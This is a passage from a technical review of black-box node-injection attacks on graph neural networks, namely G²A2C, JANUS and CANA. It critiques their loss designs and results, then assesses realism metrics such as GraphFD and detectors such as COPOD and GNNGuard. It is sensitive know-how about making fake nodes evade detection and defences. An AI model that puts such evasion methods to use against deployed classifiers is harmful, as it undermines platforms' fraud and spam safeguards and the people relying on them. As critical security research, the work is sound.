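Ju and colleagues call the critic the value predictor. It estimates the final loss from the current graph and the victim's current output. They compare its interaction with the generator to the game in a GAN, but the similarity is limited because the critic is trained to predict the reward accurately and the generator is not rewarded for fooling it. The critic also never learns to distinguish real nodes from fake ones, so it does not make the fake nodes more realistic.

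Realism depends on a feature loss. For binary data it is

$$\mathcal{L}_f = \left(\frac{\|x_{\text{fake}}\|}{\|X\|} - \beta_f\right)^2,$$

where $\beta_f$ is the budget for differing from real features. The main experiments set $\beta_f = 0$. Taken literally, this would reward a fake paper with no words at all, so the code presumably compares the fake node's word count with the average. GA2C's version does this directly, by penalising the squared difference between the number of words and a budget equal to the average. Either way, the loss restricts how many words a fake paper has and not which ones, so an absurd combination of words costs nothing.

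For continuous data, the loss is a divergence between the generated and real feature distributions, minus $\beta_f$. Subtracting a constant does not change the gradient, so $\beta_f$ could not influence training if the loss were used as printed. But raising it to 0.5 brought the GCN's accuracy below 10% on every dataset in the budget experiment, so the code must use it differently. That result also shows how much the feature constraint weakens the attack.

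It is less clear how the reward trains the features. GA2C's published algorithm stores only the edge choices for training, so the reward would reach the node generator only through the edge sampler. It would then favour features that make a successful edge more likely, rather than features that do more damage once the edge exists. Still, the generated features work better than random ones. When an adapted Nettack chose the edges, the generated features raised the misclassification rate on Reddit from 31.2% to 63.2%.

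### How much the queries help

With one fake node and one edge per target, G²A2C beat the best baseline on all eight datasets, by 1.1 to 6.8 percentage points. On Cora, it raised a GCN's misclassification rate from 18.4% to 36.3%, compared with 29.5% for TDGIA. On Reddit, it raised the rate from 8.5% to 98.7%. Its gains over the baselines are modest given that it could query the victim throughout training, while they used only a surrogate GCN.

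Ju and colleagues attribute G²A2C's advantage to avoiding surrogates that differ from the victim. To test this, they attacked three other models while keeping the baselines' surrogate the same: SGC, which is a GCN without the ReLU step; a graph attention network; and APPNP, which spreads predictions across the graph. If mismatch were the baselines' main problem, G²A2C's lead should grow on these victims. On Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed, its lead over the better of TDGIA and G-NIA shrank in seven of the nine cases. The clear exception was APPNP on Pubmed, where the lead grew from 5.8 to 13.2 points. Querying the victim directly seems to help, but mostly for reasons other than avoiding mismatch.

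The victim's answers may help less when their number is limited. In *Query-Based and Unnoticeable Graph Injection Attack from Neighborhood Perspective*, Liu, Huang and Zuo (2025) gave G²A2C the same maximum number of queries per fake node as their own attack and used it to try to lower accuracy on the whole test set. With fake nodes equal to 5% of the graph, accuracy averaged over three undefended models stayed at 0.953 on Cora and 0.974 on Pubmed. Figures this high are presumably relative to accuracy on the clean graph. G²A2C was the weakest of the eight attacks on both datasets. Liu and colleagues attribute this to its focus on single targets, which makes it poor at dividing a budget among many nodes. The query limit could also be responsible, but they did not test the two explanations separately.

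### How JANUS generates a fake node

In *JANUS*, Zhang, Pei and colleagues add a discriminator to an attack of this kind. They argue that G²A2C relies on a crude rule for realism, while CANA considers only the area around each fake node, so nodes that look normal individually could add up to a visible anomaly. Their attack builds each fake node in five steps:

1. A GCN reads the target's neighbourhood out to a fixed number of steps. The state $h$ combines the sum of the node representations, their maximum in each dimension and the target's own representation, so that the generator can fit the fake node to its surroundings.
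2. A small network uses $h$ to draw a latent code $c$, which consists of a category and 15 continuous numbers. There are as many categories as classes in the dataset. The code is meant to control what kind of node the generator produces, and random noise $z$ adds variety.
3. The generator computes features from $h$, $c$ and $z$. It uses Gumbel noise for binary features and a learned normal distribution for continuous ones, as in G²A2C.
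4. The edge sampler scores the candidates, adds a bonus for the target's existing neighbours and draws an edge.
5. The victim classifies the target. The reward is the rise in its loss, plus a bonus for a misclassification.

The bonus in step 4 is supposed to create triangles, which are common in real networks. A triangle forms only if the fake node links to both the target and one of its neighbours, which is impossible in the main experiments because they allow one edge per fake node. In those experiments, the bonus only makes the fake node more likely to attach to a neighbour instead of the target. That puts the fake node two steps from the target, where it usually has less influence.

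The generator minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{policy}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{info}} + \lambda_{\text{OT}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{OT}}.$$

The first term is the actor's loss, based on the advantage. The other three are for realism.

### The discriminator and the latent code

The discriminator is a graph isomorphism network, a GNN that adds up neighbours' representations instead of averaging them, and it trains with the least-squares GAN loss. In the usual form of that loss, the discriminator aims to score real samples 1 and generated ones 0, and the generator minimises

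$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\left[(D(G') - 1)^2\right],$$

where $G'$ is the modified subgraph. The slope with respect to the score is $D(G') - 1$, which is −1 for a subgraph scored 0 and only −0.1 for one scored 0.9. The most obvious fakes therefore give the strongest signal, which avoids the weakness in Greedy-GAN's loss.

Zhang, Pei and colleagues describe this as a global constraint, but the generator outputs only a modified subgraph around one target. That subgraph excludes fake nodes elsewhere in the graph, so the discriminator can't detect the slow build-up of anomalies that motivated the design. The discriminator's signal may not reach the edge choices either. The features have a usable gradient, but the paper describes no way to approximate a gradient through the random sampling of edges. If the code doesn't include one, the victim's reward trains the edge sampler,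 and the discriminator affects it at most indirectly.

The information term comes from InfoGAN, a GAN variant that makes its output depend on a chosen code. A network $Q$ tries to recover $c$ from $g$, the discriminator's representation of the modified subgraph, and both $Q$ and the generator minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{info}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log Q(c \mid g)\right].$$

This is meant to maximise the mutual information $I(c;g)$, the amount that the subgraph reveals about the code. The relevant bound is

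$$I(c;g) \;\geq\; H(c) + \mathbb{E}\left[\log Q(c\mid g)\right],$$

where $H(c)$ is the entropy of the code. InfoGAN draws its codes from a fixed distribution, so $H(c)$ is a constant and can be left out of the loss. Here a network chooses the distribution. If it always chose category 3, $Q$ could always guess correctly and the discrete part of the loss would be zero, but the code would carry no information. The network could also tie the code so closely to the neighbourhood that $Q$ could infer it from the real nodes, even if the generator ignored it.

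Even when the term works as intended, it only makes the codes recognisable. Its loss doesn't compare anything with real data, although Zhang, Pei and colleagues claim that it forces the generator to learn the structural patterns of the original graph. A generator could satisfy the term by giving each category its own rare word, which would make the fake nodes easier to spot. Only the discriminator and the transport term discourage this.

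### The optimal-transport term

Optimal transport measures the distance between two sets of points by the cheapest way of moving one onto the other. For each target, the attack selects $n$ well-connected real nodes nearby, with features $x_1, \dots, x_n$. The cost for a fake node with features $x$ is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{OT}}(x) = \min_{\gamma}\; \sum_{j=1}^{n} \gamma_j \,\|x - x_j\|^2,$$

where $\gamma_j$ is the share of the fake node's weight that moves to real node $j$. Zhang, Pei and colleagues say that this aligns the fake features with the manifold of real ones, meaning the curved surface or set of clusters on which real nodes lie.

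They give the real nodes equal weights, so in standard optimal transport each must receive exactly $1/n$. With a single starting point, there is only one way to do that. The minimum has nothing to choose between, and the cost becomes

$$\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n \|x-x_j\|^2 = \|x-\bar{x}\|^2 + \frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n\|x_j-\bar{x}\|^2,$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the mean of the real nodes. The last term doesn't depend on $x$, so the loss simply pulls each fake node towards the mean.

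The printed constraint is looser. It requires only that the shares are non-negative and add up to 1, so the optimal plan sends everything to the closest real node, and the objective value is $\min_j \|x-x_j\|^2$.

With one feature and two real nodes at 0 and 2, the costs are as follows.

| Fake node's value | Equal weights | Free weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 5 | 1 |

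With equal weights, the best value for a fake node is 1, which no real node has, and an exact copy of a real node has twice the loss. If the real nodes lay on a circle, the best position would be its centre. With free weights, the best fake node is a copy of a real one, and every fake node could copy the same one without penalty.

The code probably uses equal weights, since the paper names the Sinkhorn algorithm as its solver and the standard version fixes the weights on both sides. If the features are exact zeros and ones, adding a word then lowers the loss term only if more than half of the selected real nodes have that word. Few words in Cora are likely to be that common in any group of papers, so minimising this term alone pushes the generator towards papers with almost no words.

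Neither version matches distributions, because each fake node has its own transport problem. A joint problem would compare all the fake nodes with all the real ones. In the example, its transport cost would be 0 for two fake nodes at 0 and 2, and 1 for two fake nodes at 1. The separate problems with equal weights give these pairs average transport costs of 2 and 1, so the pair at 1 gets the lower cost even though it looks less like the real data.

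The term does discourage extreme values. For a fake node at −20, it would be 442 with equal weights and 400 with free ones. It also has a useful gradient when real and fake nodes don't overlap, which was one of the reasons for choosing it. But a simple penalty on distance from the local mean would have the same effect as the equal-weights version.

### Results with one fake node and one edge

Zhang, Pei and colleagues attacked a two-layer GCN on eight datasets, giving each attack one fake node with one edge per target. The table gives misclassification rates in per cent, averaged over ten runs. The first four datasets have binary features, and the paper treats the features of the rest as continuous.

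| Dataset | Clean | TDGIA | G-NIA | G²A2C | JANUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 19.1 | 31.2 | 24.5 | 39.1 | 60.7 |
| Citeseer | 25.1 | 44.2 | 40.5 | 50.3 | 66.9 |
| UAI | 27.7 | 32.5 | 32.3 | 34.3 | 46.4 |
| Amazon Photo | 17.8 | 34.1 | 25.0 | 33.3 | 41.0 |
| OGB-Products | 23.2 | 95.3 | 97.1 | 96.0 | 98.6 |
| Cora-ML | 14.4 | 68.7 | 69.3 | 72.6 | 79.3 |
| Pubmed | 21.9 | 70.9 | 68.1 | 73.4 | 89.5 |
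| Wiki-CS | 18.3 | 84.2 | 79.3 | 86.1 | 91.8 |

JANUS leads on every dataset, with its largest gains on Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed. The G²A2C figures for Cora and Citeseer are slightly higher than those Ju and colleagues reported, so a weak reimplementation doesn't explain JANUS's lead over G²A2C on those two datasets.

The Cora-ML results are harder to interpret. With the same budget and a GCN victim, *Highly Imperceptible Black-Box Graph Injection Attacks with Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao and Zhang, 2025) reports 34.8% for G²A2C, and *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks* (Lan and Yuan, 2026) reports 35.2%. Both are less than half of the 72.6% in the table. Their figures for TDGIA are also far lower than the table's, which suggests that the setups differ. The most likely difference is that JANUS's experiments treat the features as continuous,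 which gives every attack more freedom.

An attack may not need a discriminator to succeed about as often as JANUS, which had a success rate of 60.7%. TEANI and TIRBA, the attacks these two papers introduce, also learn from rewards but have no discriminator, and they reached 59.7% and 63.8% on Cora. These figures come from separate experiments, so small differences between them mean little.

### Realism and defences

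The evidence for realism comes from OGB-Products, a network of products with continuous features. Zhang, Pei and colleagues plot the distance from each fake node to the most similar real node and to its neighbours. JANUS has the lowest value on both measures, though the values appear only in a chart. With free weights, the transport term would minimise nearly the same quantity as the first measure, so a low value there would be unsurprising.

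The paper also tests the fake nodes on OGB-Products with Isolation Forest, a general outlier detector, and reports its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random fake node as more unusual than a random real one. The AUC was 0.48 for JANUS, about the same as guessing, and 0.90 for TDGIA combined with HAO, a term that keeps fake nodes similar to their neighbours. This is a good result, but it covers only one detector and one dataset, where JANUS adds least to the success rate, only 1.5 points over G-NIA. The paper gives no detection results for Cora or Citeseer, where the attack's lead is largest and where the transport term could favour nearly blank papers.

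Attacks on defended models had a larger budget of 1,000 fake nodes with two edges each on Citeseer and 2,099 with seven each on OGB-Products. Against GNNGuard, JANUS reached misclassification rates of 60.4% on Citeseer and 93.2% on OGB-Products, compared with 49.6% and 90.9% for TDGIA with HAO. Against FLAG, which trains the victim on features with adversarial noise, JANUS reached 50.5% and 98.1%, compared with 47.9% and 87.3%. The paper doesn't give the defended models' error rates on clean data, so how much each attack raised them is unknown.

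### Removing parts of JANUS

Zhang, Pei and colleagues tested which parts matter by attacking Citeseer again with the transport term, the global module, or both removed. The table gives the success rate in per cent.

| Version | GCN | GNNGuard | FLAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 43.2 | 39.2 | 36.3 |
| Reward and transport | 52.6 | 47.9 | 40.7 |
| Reward and global module | 58.3 | 49.7 | 43.2 |
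| Full attack | 66.9 | 56.7 | 46.8 |

The global module contains both the discriminator and the latent code. No version removes only the discriminator, so the discriminator's share of the 15-point gain on the GCN is unknown. The latent code could account for some of the gain by making the generator explore more varied nodes.

The full attack's results against GNNGuard and FLAG are 3.7 points lower here than in the main defence test, and the paper doesn't explain why. The attack may have used one edge per fake node instead of two, since the GCN result matches the one-edge experiment.

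Zhang, Pei and colleagues conclude that realism makes the attack more effective. They also call the two constraints synergistic, but the table doesn't show synergy. On the GCN, transport alone adds 9.4 points and the global module alone adds 15.1, a total of 24.5, while the two together add 23.7. The combined gain is also smaller than the sum of the separate gains against each of the two defences.

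The second claim needs a different explanation. A realism term can only help by leading training to better nodes. It can't raise the best success rate a generator could achieve, because the generator could have produced the same nodes without it. Such help is plausible on Citeseer, where a fake paper has 3,703 possible words and the reward is a single number. The discriminator and the transport term provide a gradient for each word, which may steer the generator towards words the victim has learned to use.

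The reward-only version also looks poorly trained. It reached 43.2%, while G²A2C, which relies on rewards and a simple feature loss, reached 50.3% in the same paper. Some of the gain from adding the realism terms may therefore be due to a weak baseline. None of these versions has a detection score, so the experiment doesn't show which part makes the nodes more realistic.

As of February 2026, the JANUS preprint had not been revised since its first version in September 2025, and it contains no link to code. Lan and Yuan did not use JANUS as a baseline in July 2026. G²A2C has become a common baseline because Ju and colleagues released its code.

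### The cost of queries

Neither the G²A2C paper nor the JANUS paper reports how many queries its attack used. JANUS trains for up to 10,000 epochs and stops after 15 without improvement. If each epoch tests one fake node, a full run would need at least 10,000 queries, though early stopping might end it much sooner.

The type of answer also matters, because the rewards depend on the victim's probabilities and many services return only a label. An experiment with GA2C gives some idea of how much this weakens the attack. Ju and colleagues replaced the usual reward with one based on accuracy, which ignores any change too small to flip a label. With three fake nodes per target on Cora, the GCN's accuracy fell to 71.3%, whereas the usual reward brought it down to 57.1%.

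*GRAPHTEXTACK* (2025) queries the victim directly to attack GNNs that use language models to process the text attached to each node. In its experiments, direct queries were more computationally efficient than training a surrogate.

Outside an experiment, the risk of detection may limit the attacker more than computation does. Researchers can test a fake node on a private copy of the graph and then delete it. On a live social network, the attacker would usually have to create an account and add its links before the platform's model could respond. Each query would then be a visible injection, and the early ones would come from a generator that had not yet learned to make realistic nodes.

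## Measuring the distance between generated and real nodes

Researchers check whether fake nodes are imperceptible by running detectors on them or by computing their distance from real nodes. Computing a distance requires no detector, but some formulas use only the edges and others mainly the features. Graph Fréchet Distance (GraphFD) uses both. Tao, Cao and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Rethinking the Imperceptibility of Node Injection Attack on Graphs*, an earlier version of their paper on CANA, a framework that adds an ego-network discriminator to existing injection attacks.

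### Degrees and connected components

The degree distribution gives the share of nodes with one link, two links and so on. Injection changes it in two ways, because the fake nodes have degrees of their own and each of their links adds one to a real node's degree. Fang and colleagues point out that earlier attacks usually gave every fake node the average degree, which adds many nodes of the same degree at once. Suppose 10% of 3,000 real nodes have four links, and an attacker adds 150 fake nodes with four links each. Leaving aside the changes to real nodes, the share with four links rises to

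$$\frac{300+150}{3{,}150} \approx 14.3\%.$$

If the attacker drew the degrees from the real distribution, only about 15 of the fake nodes would have four links and the share would stay at 10%. GANI samples degrees for this reason and caps them at twice the average.

The degree distribution doesn't record which nodes are linked. *PolyGraph Discrepancy* (Krimmel, Hartout and colleagues, 2025), a paper on evaluating models that generate whole graphs, uses this fact to build a difficult test. It replaces two edges, A–B and C–D, with A–D and C–B. All four nodes keep their degrees, even if the new pairs have nothing in common. Similarly, a fake paper in a citation graph could cite an ordinary number of papers, all unrelated to it.

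The number of connected components, which Wang and colleagues used to check Greedy-GAN's edges, is even less informative. A fake node whose links reach $m$ separate pieces of the graph joins them into one, so the count falls by $m-1$. Wang and colleagues found a drop of about seven on Cora, which requires only about seven merges among some 680 new edges. The count would be useless on the graphs in CANA's experiments, because Tao and colleagues kept only the largest component of each. It starts at 1 and stays there as long as every fake node connects to the graph.

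### Closest attribute distance

For $k$ fake nodes with features $\hat{x}_i$ and real nodes with features $x_v$, the closest attribute distance (CAD) is

$$\mathrm{CAD} = \frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\min_{v}\|\hat{x}_i - x_v\|_2.$$

With binary features, the squared distance is the number of words that differ, so a fake paper that differs from the nearest real one by nine words has a distance of 3.

A fake node that copies a real node's features has a distance of 0. The average is also 0 if every fake node copies the same real node, or if they all copy an outlier, so CAD can't detect mode collapse. It also doesn't account for edges, so the versions of GAFNC that copied real features would score 0 no matter which nodes the fake nodes were linked to.

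A score of 0 is also abnormal. On ogbn-products, the Amazon network, the average distance from a real product to the most similar other product is 0.73. A set of fake nodes that scored far below that would contain suspiciously close copies, which a search for duplicates could find, so an attacker's best target is the clean value of 0.73.

### Smoothness

Smoothness compares each fake node with its neighbours $N(i)$:

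$$\mathrm{Smoothness} = \frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{1}{|N(i)|}\sum_{u\in N(i)}\|\hat{x}_i - x_u\|_2.$$

Despite the name, a lower value means a smoother graph. A copied paper placed among unrelated papers has a CAD of 0 but a high smoothness score. (The similarity modification rate makes a related comparison between a target and its neighbours.)

An attacker can lower the smoothness score by linking fake nodes to each other. For example, real nodes might have a single feature with value −1 or 1, while seven fake nodes all have the value −20. If each fake node links to the other six and to one real node at 1, its smoothness is $(21 + 6\times 0)/7 = 3$, but its CAD is still 19. A fake node with one link can also score 0 on both measures by copying its neighbour's features. Real neighbours are seldom identical, however, and Tao and colleagues criticise HAO, the term that makes fake nodes similar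 to their neighbours, for assuming that smoother is always better.

These measures may reveal little about nodes with real features. *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers* (2024) describes an attack that connects graphs to real users from other graphs in the same dataset, without altering the users' features. On the GossipCop dataset, larger attack budgets raised the measured homophily for all but one of the attacked models. The paper concludes that removing nodes with lower homophily than any in the training data wouldn't be an effective defence.

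Tao and colleagues applied CANA and HAO to the attacks G-NIA, TDGIA and PGD. PGD (projected gradient descent) is a standard method that repeatedly moves features along the gradient and returns them to the allowed range. The table gives CAD first and smoothness second.

| | ogbn-products | ogbn-arxiv | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real nodes | 0.73 / 0.96 | 0.35 / 0.57 | 0.85 / 1.08 |
| G-NIA | 28.01 / 29.38 | 3.38 / 3.64 | 7.79 / 8.19 |
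| G-NIA + HAO | 15.05 / 16.49 | 3.14 / 3.36 | 7.79 / 8.19 |
| G-NIA + CANA | 1.11 / 1.67 | 0.46 / 0.67 | 0.99 / 1.44 |
| TDGIA | 162.47 / 164.53 | 5.64 / 5.87 | 67.36 / 67.65 |
| TDGIA + HAO | 163.16 / 165.23 | 5.06 / 5.29 | 68.36 / 68.65 |
| TDGIA + CANA | 18.52 / 19.34 | 1.36 / 1.55 | 7.69 / 7.90 |
| PGD | 23.09 / 23.95 | 6.02 / 6.27 | 10.56 / 10.77 |
| PGD + HAO | 22.30 / 23.12 | 5.69 / 5.93 | 10.03 / 10.21 |
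| PGD + CANA | 3.63 / 4.15 | 4.20 / 4.44 | 7.29 / 7.51 |

CANA lowers both measures in every case, but only G-NIA's fake nodes come close to the clean values. On ogbn-products, CANA reduces their CAD from 38 times the clean value to 1.5 times. With CANA, TDGIA's CAD is still 25 times the clean value on that dataset, and PGD's is 12 times the clean value on ogbn-arxiv. This may be because G-NIA trains one generator for many targets, while the other two optimise the fake nodes directly. The attacks also differ in other ways, so the table isn't enough to confirm this.

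HAO has much less effect, and it slightly raises smoothness for TDGIA on two of the three graphs. G-NIA's results on Reddit are identical with and without HAO, so either HAO changed nothing or the row is a copying error.

The two measures are nearly the same when fake nodes are far from the real data. A node 160 units from the nearest real product is also about 160 units from the products it links to. If a fake node's neighbours are all real, its smoothness can't be lower than its CAD, because the nearest real node is at least as close as any neighbour. The difference between smoothness and CAD is informative only when the features are realistic. It is 0.23 for real products and 0.56 for G-NIA with CANA, which suggests that these fake products resemble real ones but fit less well with the products they link to. On ogbn-arxiv the corresponding differences are 0.22 and 0.21, so there is no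 sign of a poorer fit there.

*JANUS* takes its smoothness measure from a different source, so its values may not be comparable with CANA's.

### Graph Fréchet Distance

GraphFD compares the fake nodes with the real ones as groups. An encoder, which is itself a GNN, turns the ego network around each node into a vector. If $\mu_r$ and $\Sigma_r$ are the mean and covariance matrix of the vectors for real nodes, and $\mu_m$ and $\Sigma_m$ are those for fake nodes, then

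$$\mathrm{GraphFD} = \|\mu_r-\mu_m\|_2^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_m-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_m)^{1/2}\right).$$

Tao and colleagues adapted it from the Fréchet Inception Distance, a common measure for image generators. In one dimension, with standard deviations $\sigma_r$ and $\sigma_m$, it becomes

$$(\mu_r-\mu_m)^2 + (\sigma_r-\sigma_m)^2.$$

Suppose the real values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.

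| Fake values | Mean | Variance | GraphFD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread around 3 | 3 | 0.25 | $3^2 + 0.5^2 = 9.25$ |
| All exactly 0 | 0 | 0 | $0^2 + 1^2 = 1$ |
| Half at −1, half at +1 | 0 | 1 | $0^2 + 0^2 = 0$ |

The second set has collapsed completely but scores far better than the first. The third gets a perfect score although it clearly differs from the real data, in which about 38% of values lie between −0.5 and 0.5.

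The GraphFD formula gives the squared optimal-transport distance between two normal distributions, but only a lower bound for other distributions. For example, if the real values follow a standard normal distribution and the generated values are −1 or +1 with equal probability, the squared distance is $2-2\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx 0.40$, but GraphFD is 0. So with enough samples, a high GraphFD is good evidence that the representations differ, but a low one shows only that their means and covariances are similar.

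Tao and colleagues do not report testing whether the representations are roughly normal. The representations may well not be, because ogbn-products has 35 classes, and an encoder trained to predict classes tends to place each class in its own cluster. A generator could then match the overall mean and covariance with fake nodes that lie between the clusters, where there are few real nodes.

GraphFD is also less reliable when there are few fake nodes. A single value $x$ drawn at random from the real distribution has a variance of 0, so its GraphFD in the one-dimensional example is $x^2+1$. This averages 2, which is worse than the collapsed set's score above, even though the value comes from the real data. *Beyond MMD* (2025) similarly argues that maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), the usual measure for graph generators, is unsuited to judging a single graph because it compares distributions. CANA's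 tests mostly avoid the small-sample problem by injecting about 2,000 fake nodes into each of the two smaller graphs, but GraphFD would be much less reliable for GAFNC's 20.

### CANA's results on GraphFD

The next table gives GraphFD for the same attacks, with the reduction from CANA calculated from the values in the paper's table.

| | ogbn-products | ogbn-arxiv | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-NIA | 41,300 | 2,050 | 32,900 |
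| G-NIA + HAO | 12,700 | 1,720 | 32,900 |
| G-NIA + CANA | 88.2 (−99.8%) | 1,660 (−19%) | 1,160 (−96.5%) |
| TDGIA | 1,310,000 | 3,540 | 2,300,000 |
| TDGIA + HAO | 1,320,000 | 3,240 | 2,320,000 |
| TDGIA + CANA | 16,800 (−98.7%) | 2,130 (−40%) | 25,200 (−98.9%) |
| PGD | 25,200 | 3,850 | 52,000 |
| PGD + HAO | 23,300 | 3,640 | 45,500 |
| PGD + CANA | 475 (−98.1%) | 2,460 (−36%) | 22,400 (−57%) |

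The paper's text gives the reduction for G-NIA on Reddit as 64.74%, which doesn't match its table. In another version of the results, CANA reduces the distance for G-NIA from 26,750 to 99.7 on ogbn-products (99.6%) and from 2,218 to 1,524 on ogbn-arxiv (31%). The values differ, but in both versions CANA removes nearly all of the distance on one graph and less than a third on the other.

GraphFD scores from different graphs can't be compared directly because they depend on the scale of the encoder's output, and each graph presumably has its own encoder. Doubling every number in that output would quadruple GraphFD without changing the fake nodes. The clean score doesn't help as a baseline because Tao and colleagues define it as the distance between the real nodes and themselves, which is always 0. Comparing one half of the real nodes with the other half would have given a more useful baseline.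 Without one, a score of 88.2 could be close to the ordinary variation among real nodes or well above it.

Tao and colleagues also measure diversity, using the distance between the representations of pairs of fake nodes. They write that CANA makes this distance much higher than the basic attacks do. In their table, the distance rises in six of nine cases and falls in three, and the largest rise is from 1.94 to 2.21. They give no value for real nodes.

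### GraphFD's encoder

The paper doesn't explicitly name GraphFD's encoder. Its formula for diversity includes a representation model trained on the real nodes' labels, and it uses a pretrained graph isomorphism network (GIN) to plot the ego networks. These appear to be the same model, and GraphFD probably uses it too.

If GraphFD uses the same encoder as CANA's diversity term, which pushes fake nodes apart, then that encoder was also used to train the attack. Tao and colleagues stop training only when both the misclassification rate and GraphFD have converged. GraphFD is therefore not an independent test of CANA, although the attack doesn't minimise it directly.

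The discriminator probably accounts for most of the improvement, since GraphFD on ogbn-products fell steadily as Tao and colleagues gave the discriminator's loss more weight. The discriminator and the model used to compute GraphFD are both GINs that examine the same two-step ego networks. The low scores on ogbn-products show that nodes trained to fool one GIN also score as realistic with another trained on a different task, but both GINs could miss the same problems. Tao and colleagues also found that detectors caught more fake nodes when the distance between ego-network distributions was larger. This supports using the distance to measure realism, but less strongly because the detectors also appear to use representations of ego networks.

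The choice of encoder may also help explain the weak result on ogbn-arxiv, where G-NIA with CANA has nearly normal CAD and smoothness. Because a GIN sums over neighbours, the size of an ego network strongly affects its vector. Papers in ogbn-arxiv have 14.7 links on average, compared with 7.4 for products and 3.7 for Reddit posts. Fake nodes with realistic features but too few links could therefore lie far from the typical real node. This is a guess, since the paper doesn't report GraphFD separately for features and structure.

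A GIN with random weights would be an independent check that takes little compute. *On Evaluation Metrics for Graph Generative Models* (2022) found that measures based on a random GIN gave almost the same rankings as those based on a pretrained one, and suggests three rounds of message passing with 35 numbers per node. An evaluator could draw new weights after the attack, so the generator couldn't have adapted to them. However, the paper tested ordinary graph generators, and its finding might not hold for nodes optimised to mislead a GNN.

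### Alternatives to a Fréchet distance

*GRAN is superior to GraphRNN* (2023) reports a Fréchet distance for graph generators, along with precision and coverage. Precision is the share of generated samples that lie close to real ones, and coverage is the share of real samples that have a generated one nearby. If every fake node copied the same real node, precision would be 100% and coverage would be close to zero. Low coverage matters less in an attack than in ordinary graph generation, because a few dozen fake nodes don't need to represent every kind of real node.

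MMD doesn't assume that the data are normal. It uses a kernel $k(x,y)$, which is large when $x$ and $y$ are similar, to compare similarity within each group with similarity between them:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')],$$

where $x$ and $x'$ are real and $y$ and $y'$ are generated. For the fake values at −1 and +1, the kernel $e^{-(x-y)^2/2}$ gives about 0.044, so MMD detects a difference that GraphFD misses. With a kernel ten times as wide, the result is almost zero. Krimmel and colleagues criticise MMD for this dependence on the kernel, which leaves its values without an absolute meaning.

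Their alternative, PolyGraph Discrepancy, trains a new classifier to separate real graphs from generated ones and scores it on graphs that it didn't see in training. If $D(x)$ is the classifier's probability that $x$ is real, then

$$1 + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}[\log_2 D(x)] + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{fake}}[\log_2(1-D(x))]$$

is a lower bound on the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the quantity behind the original GAN objective. The final score is the square root of this bound. A classifier that always answers 0.5 gives a score of 0. One that gives every real graph 0.9 and every generated graph 0.1 gives $\sqrt{1+\log_2 0.9}\approx 0.92$.

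An ideal classifier would score 1, the maximum, on the fake values at −1 and +1, because a continuous real variable almost never takes exactly those values. It would also score 1 on fake values at −100 and +100, although their GraphFD would be 9,801. Because the score can't exceed 1, it can't show whether a very crude attack has become somewhat less crude.

Krimmel and colleagues run their classifier on several descriptions of each graph, including degrees, clustering and GIN representations, and keep the one that best separates generated graphs from real ones. This would show an evaluator which properties distinguish the fake nodes. Using several descriptions also protects against the weaknesses of any one. When they swapped edges without changing degrees, MMD based on degrees or on a GIN had trouble detecting the change, while PolyGraph Discrepancy remained reliable. In another test, they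 followed a graph generator through training, during which the share of valid graphs generally rose. The rank correlation between training time and quality was 0.77 when quality was measured with PolyGraph Discrepancy and −0.25 when it was measured with GIN-based MMD.

None of these experiments involves an attack. To apply the method to fake nodes, an evaluator could use the ego network around each node as a graph, as Krimmel and colleagues did with real nodes from Citeseer, and add a description of the node features. They found that the score stabilised with samples of more than about 256 graphs. CANA's experiments could provide samples that large, but an attack with only a handful of fake nodes could not.

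## Testing generated nodes against detectors and defences

A combined test shows whether a filter catches the fake nodes and how much damage the missed ones do, neither of which can be determined from the distance between fake and real nodes. The researcher injects the fake nodes, runs a detector, removes every node it flags, and counts how many targets the victim model misclassifies on the remaining graph. In a poisoning attack, the filter runs before the victim model trains, and in an evasion attack, it runs before the model classifies.

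The most effective attack on an unfiltered graph may not be the most effective after filtering. On the Amazon network, Tao and colleagues found that filtering with COPOD reduced G-NIA's misclassification rate from about 99% to 21%, while G-NIA with CANA still reached 55% after filtering.

### What the detectors and defences can see

Tao and colleagues used five general-purpose outlier detectors, which work without examples of fake nodes or information about the victim model.

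| Detector | A node counts as unusual if |
|---|---|
| COPOD | its values lie far out in the tails of the individual features |
| HBOS | its values fall in nearly empty bins of each feature's histogram |
| PCA | it departs from the main correlations among the features |
| Isolation forest | a few random splits of the data are enough to separate it from the rest |
| Autoencoder | its reconstruction error is high |

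COPOD and HBOS score each feature separately. If every real node has two features that are either both 0 or both 1, a fake node with a 0 and a 1 has an ordinary value for each, so neither method would flag it, but PCA or an autoencoder could. Tao and colleagues ran all five detectors on a vector representing each node's ego network, so the detectors could respond to odd neighbours as well as odd features if the encoder preserved the difference.

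*Mitigating the Structural Bias in Graph Adversarial Defenses* (2025) divides defences into pre-processing, robust aggregators and adversarial training. Pre-processing includes removing outliers and an older method that deletes links between nodes with few words in common. GNNGuard, a robust aggregator, gives dissimilar neighbours less weight. In a simplified version, the weights are proportional to similarity. If a target has three real neighbours with similarity 0.9 each and a fake one with 0.1, the fake one gets $0.1/2.8 \approx 4\%$ of the weight, instead of 25% under a plain average. FLAG, a form of adversarial training, adds noise to the features, which prepares the victim model for slightly altered features but not for new neighbours.

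FLAG and GNNGuard do not remove nodes, so making injected nodes more realistic can weaken an attack against them. On the Amazon network, CANA made TDGIA more successful after all five filters, but reduced its misclassification rate from 33% to 27% against FLAG and from 39% to 31% against GNNGuard.

### False alarms

A detection rate means little without the false-positive rate, the share of real nodes that the detector flags.

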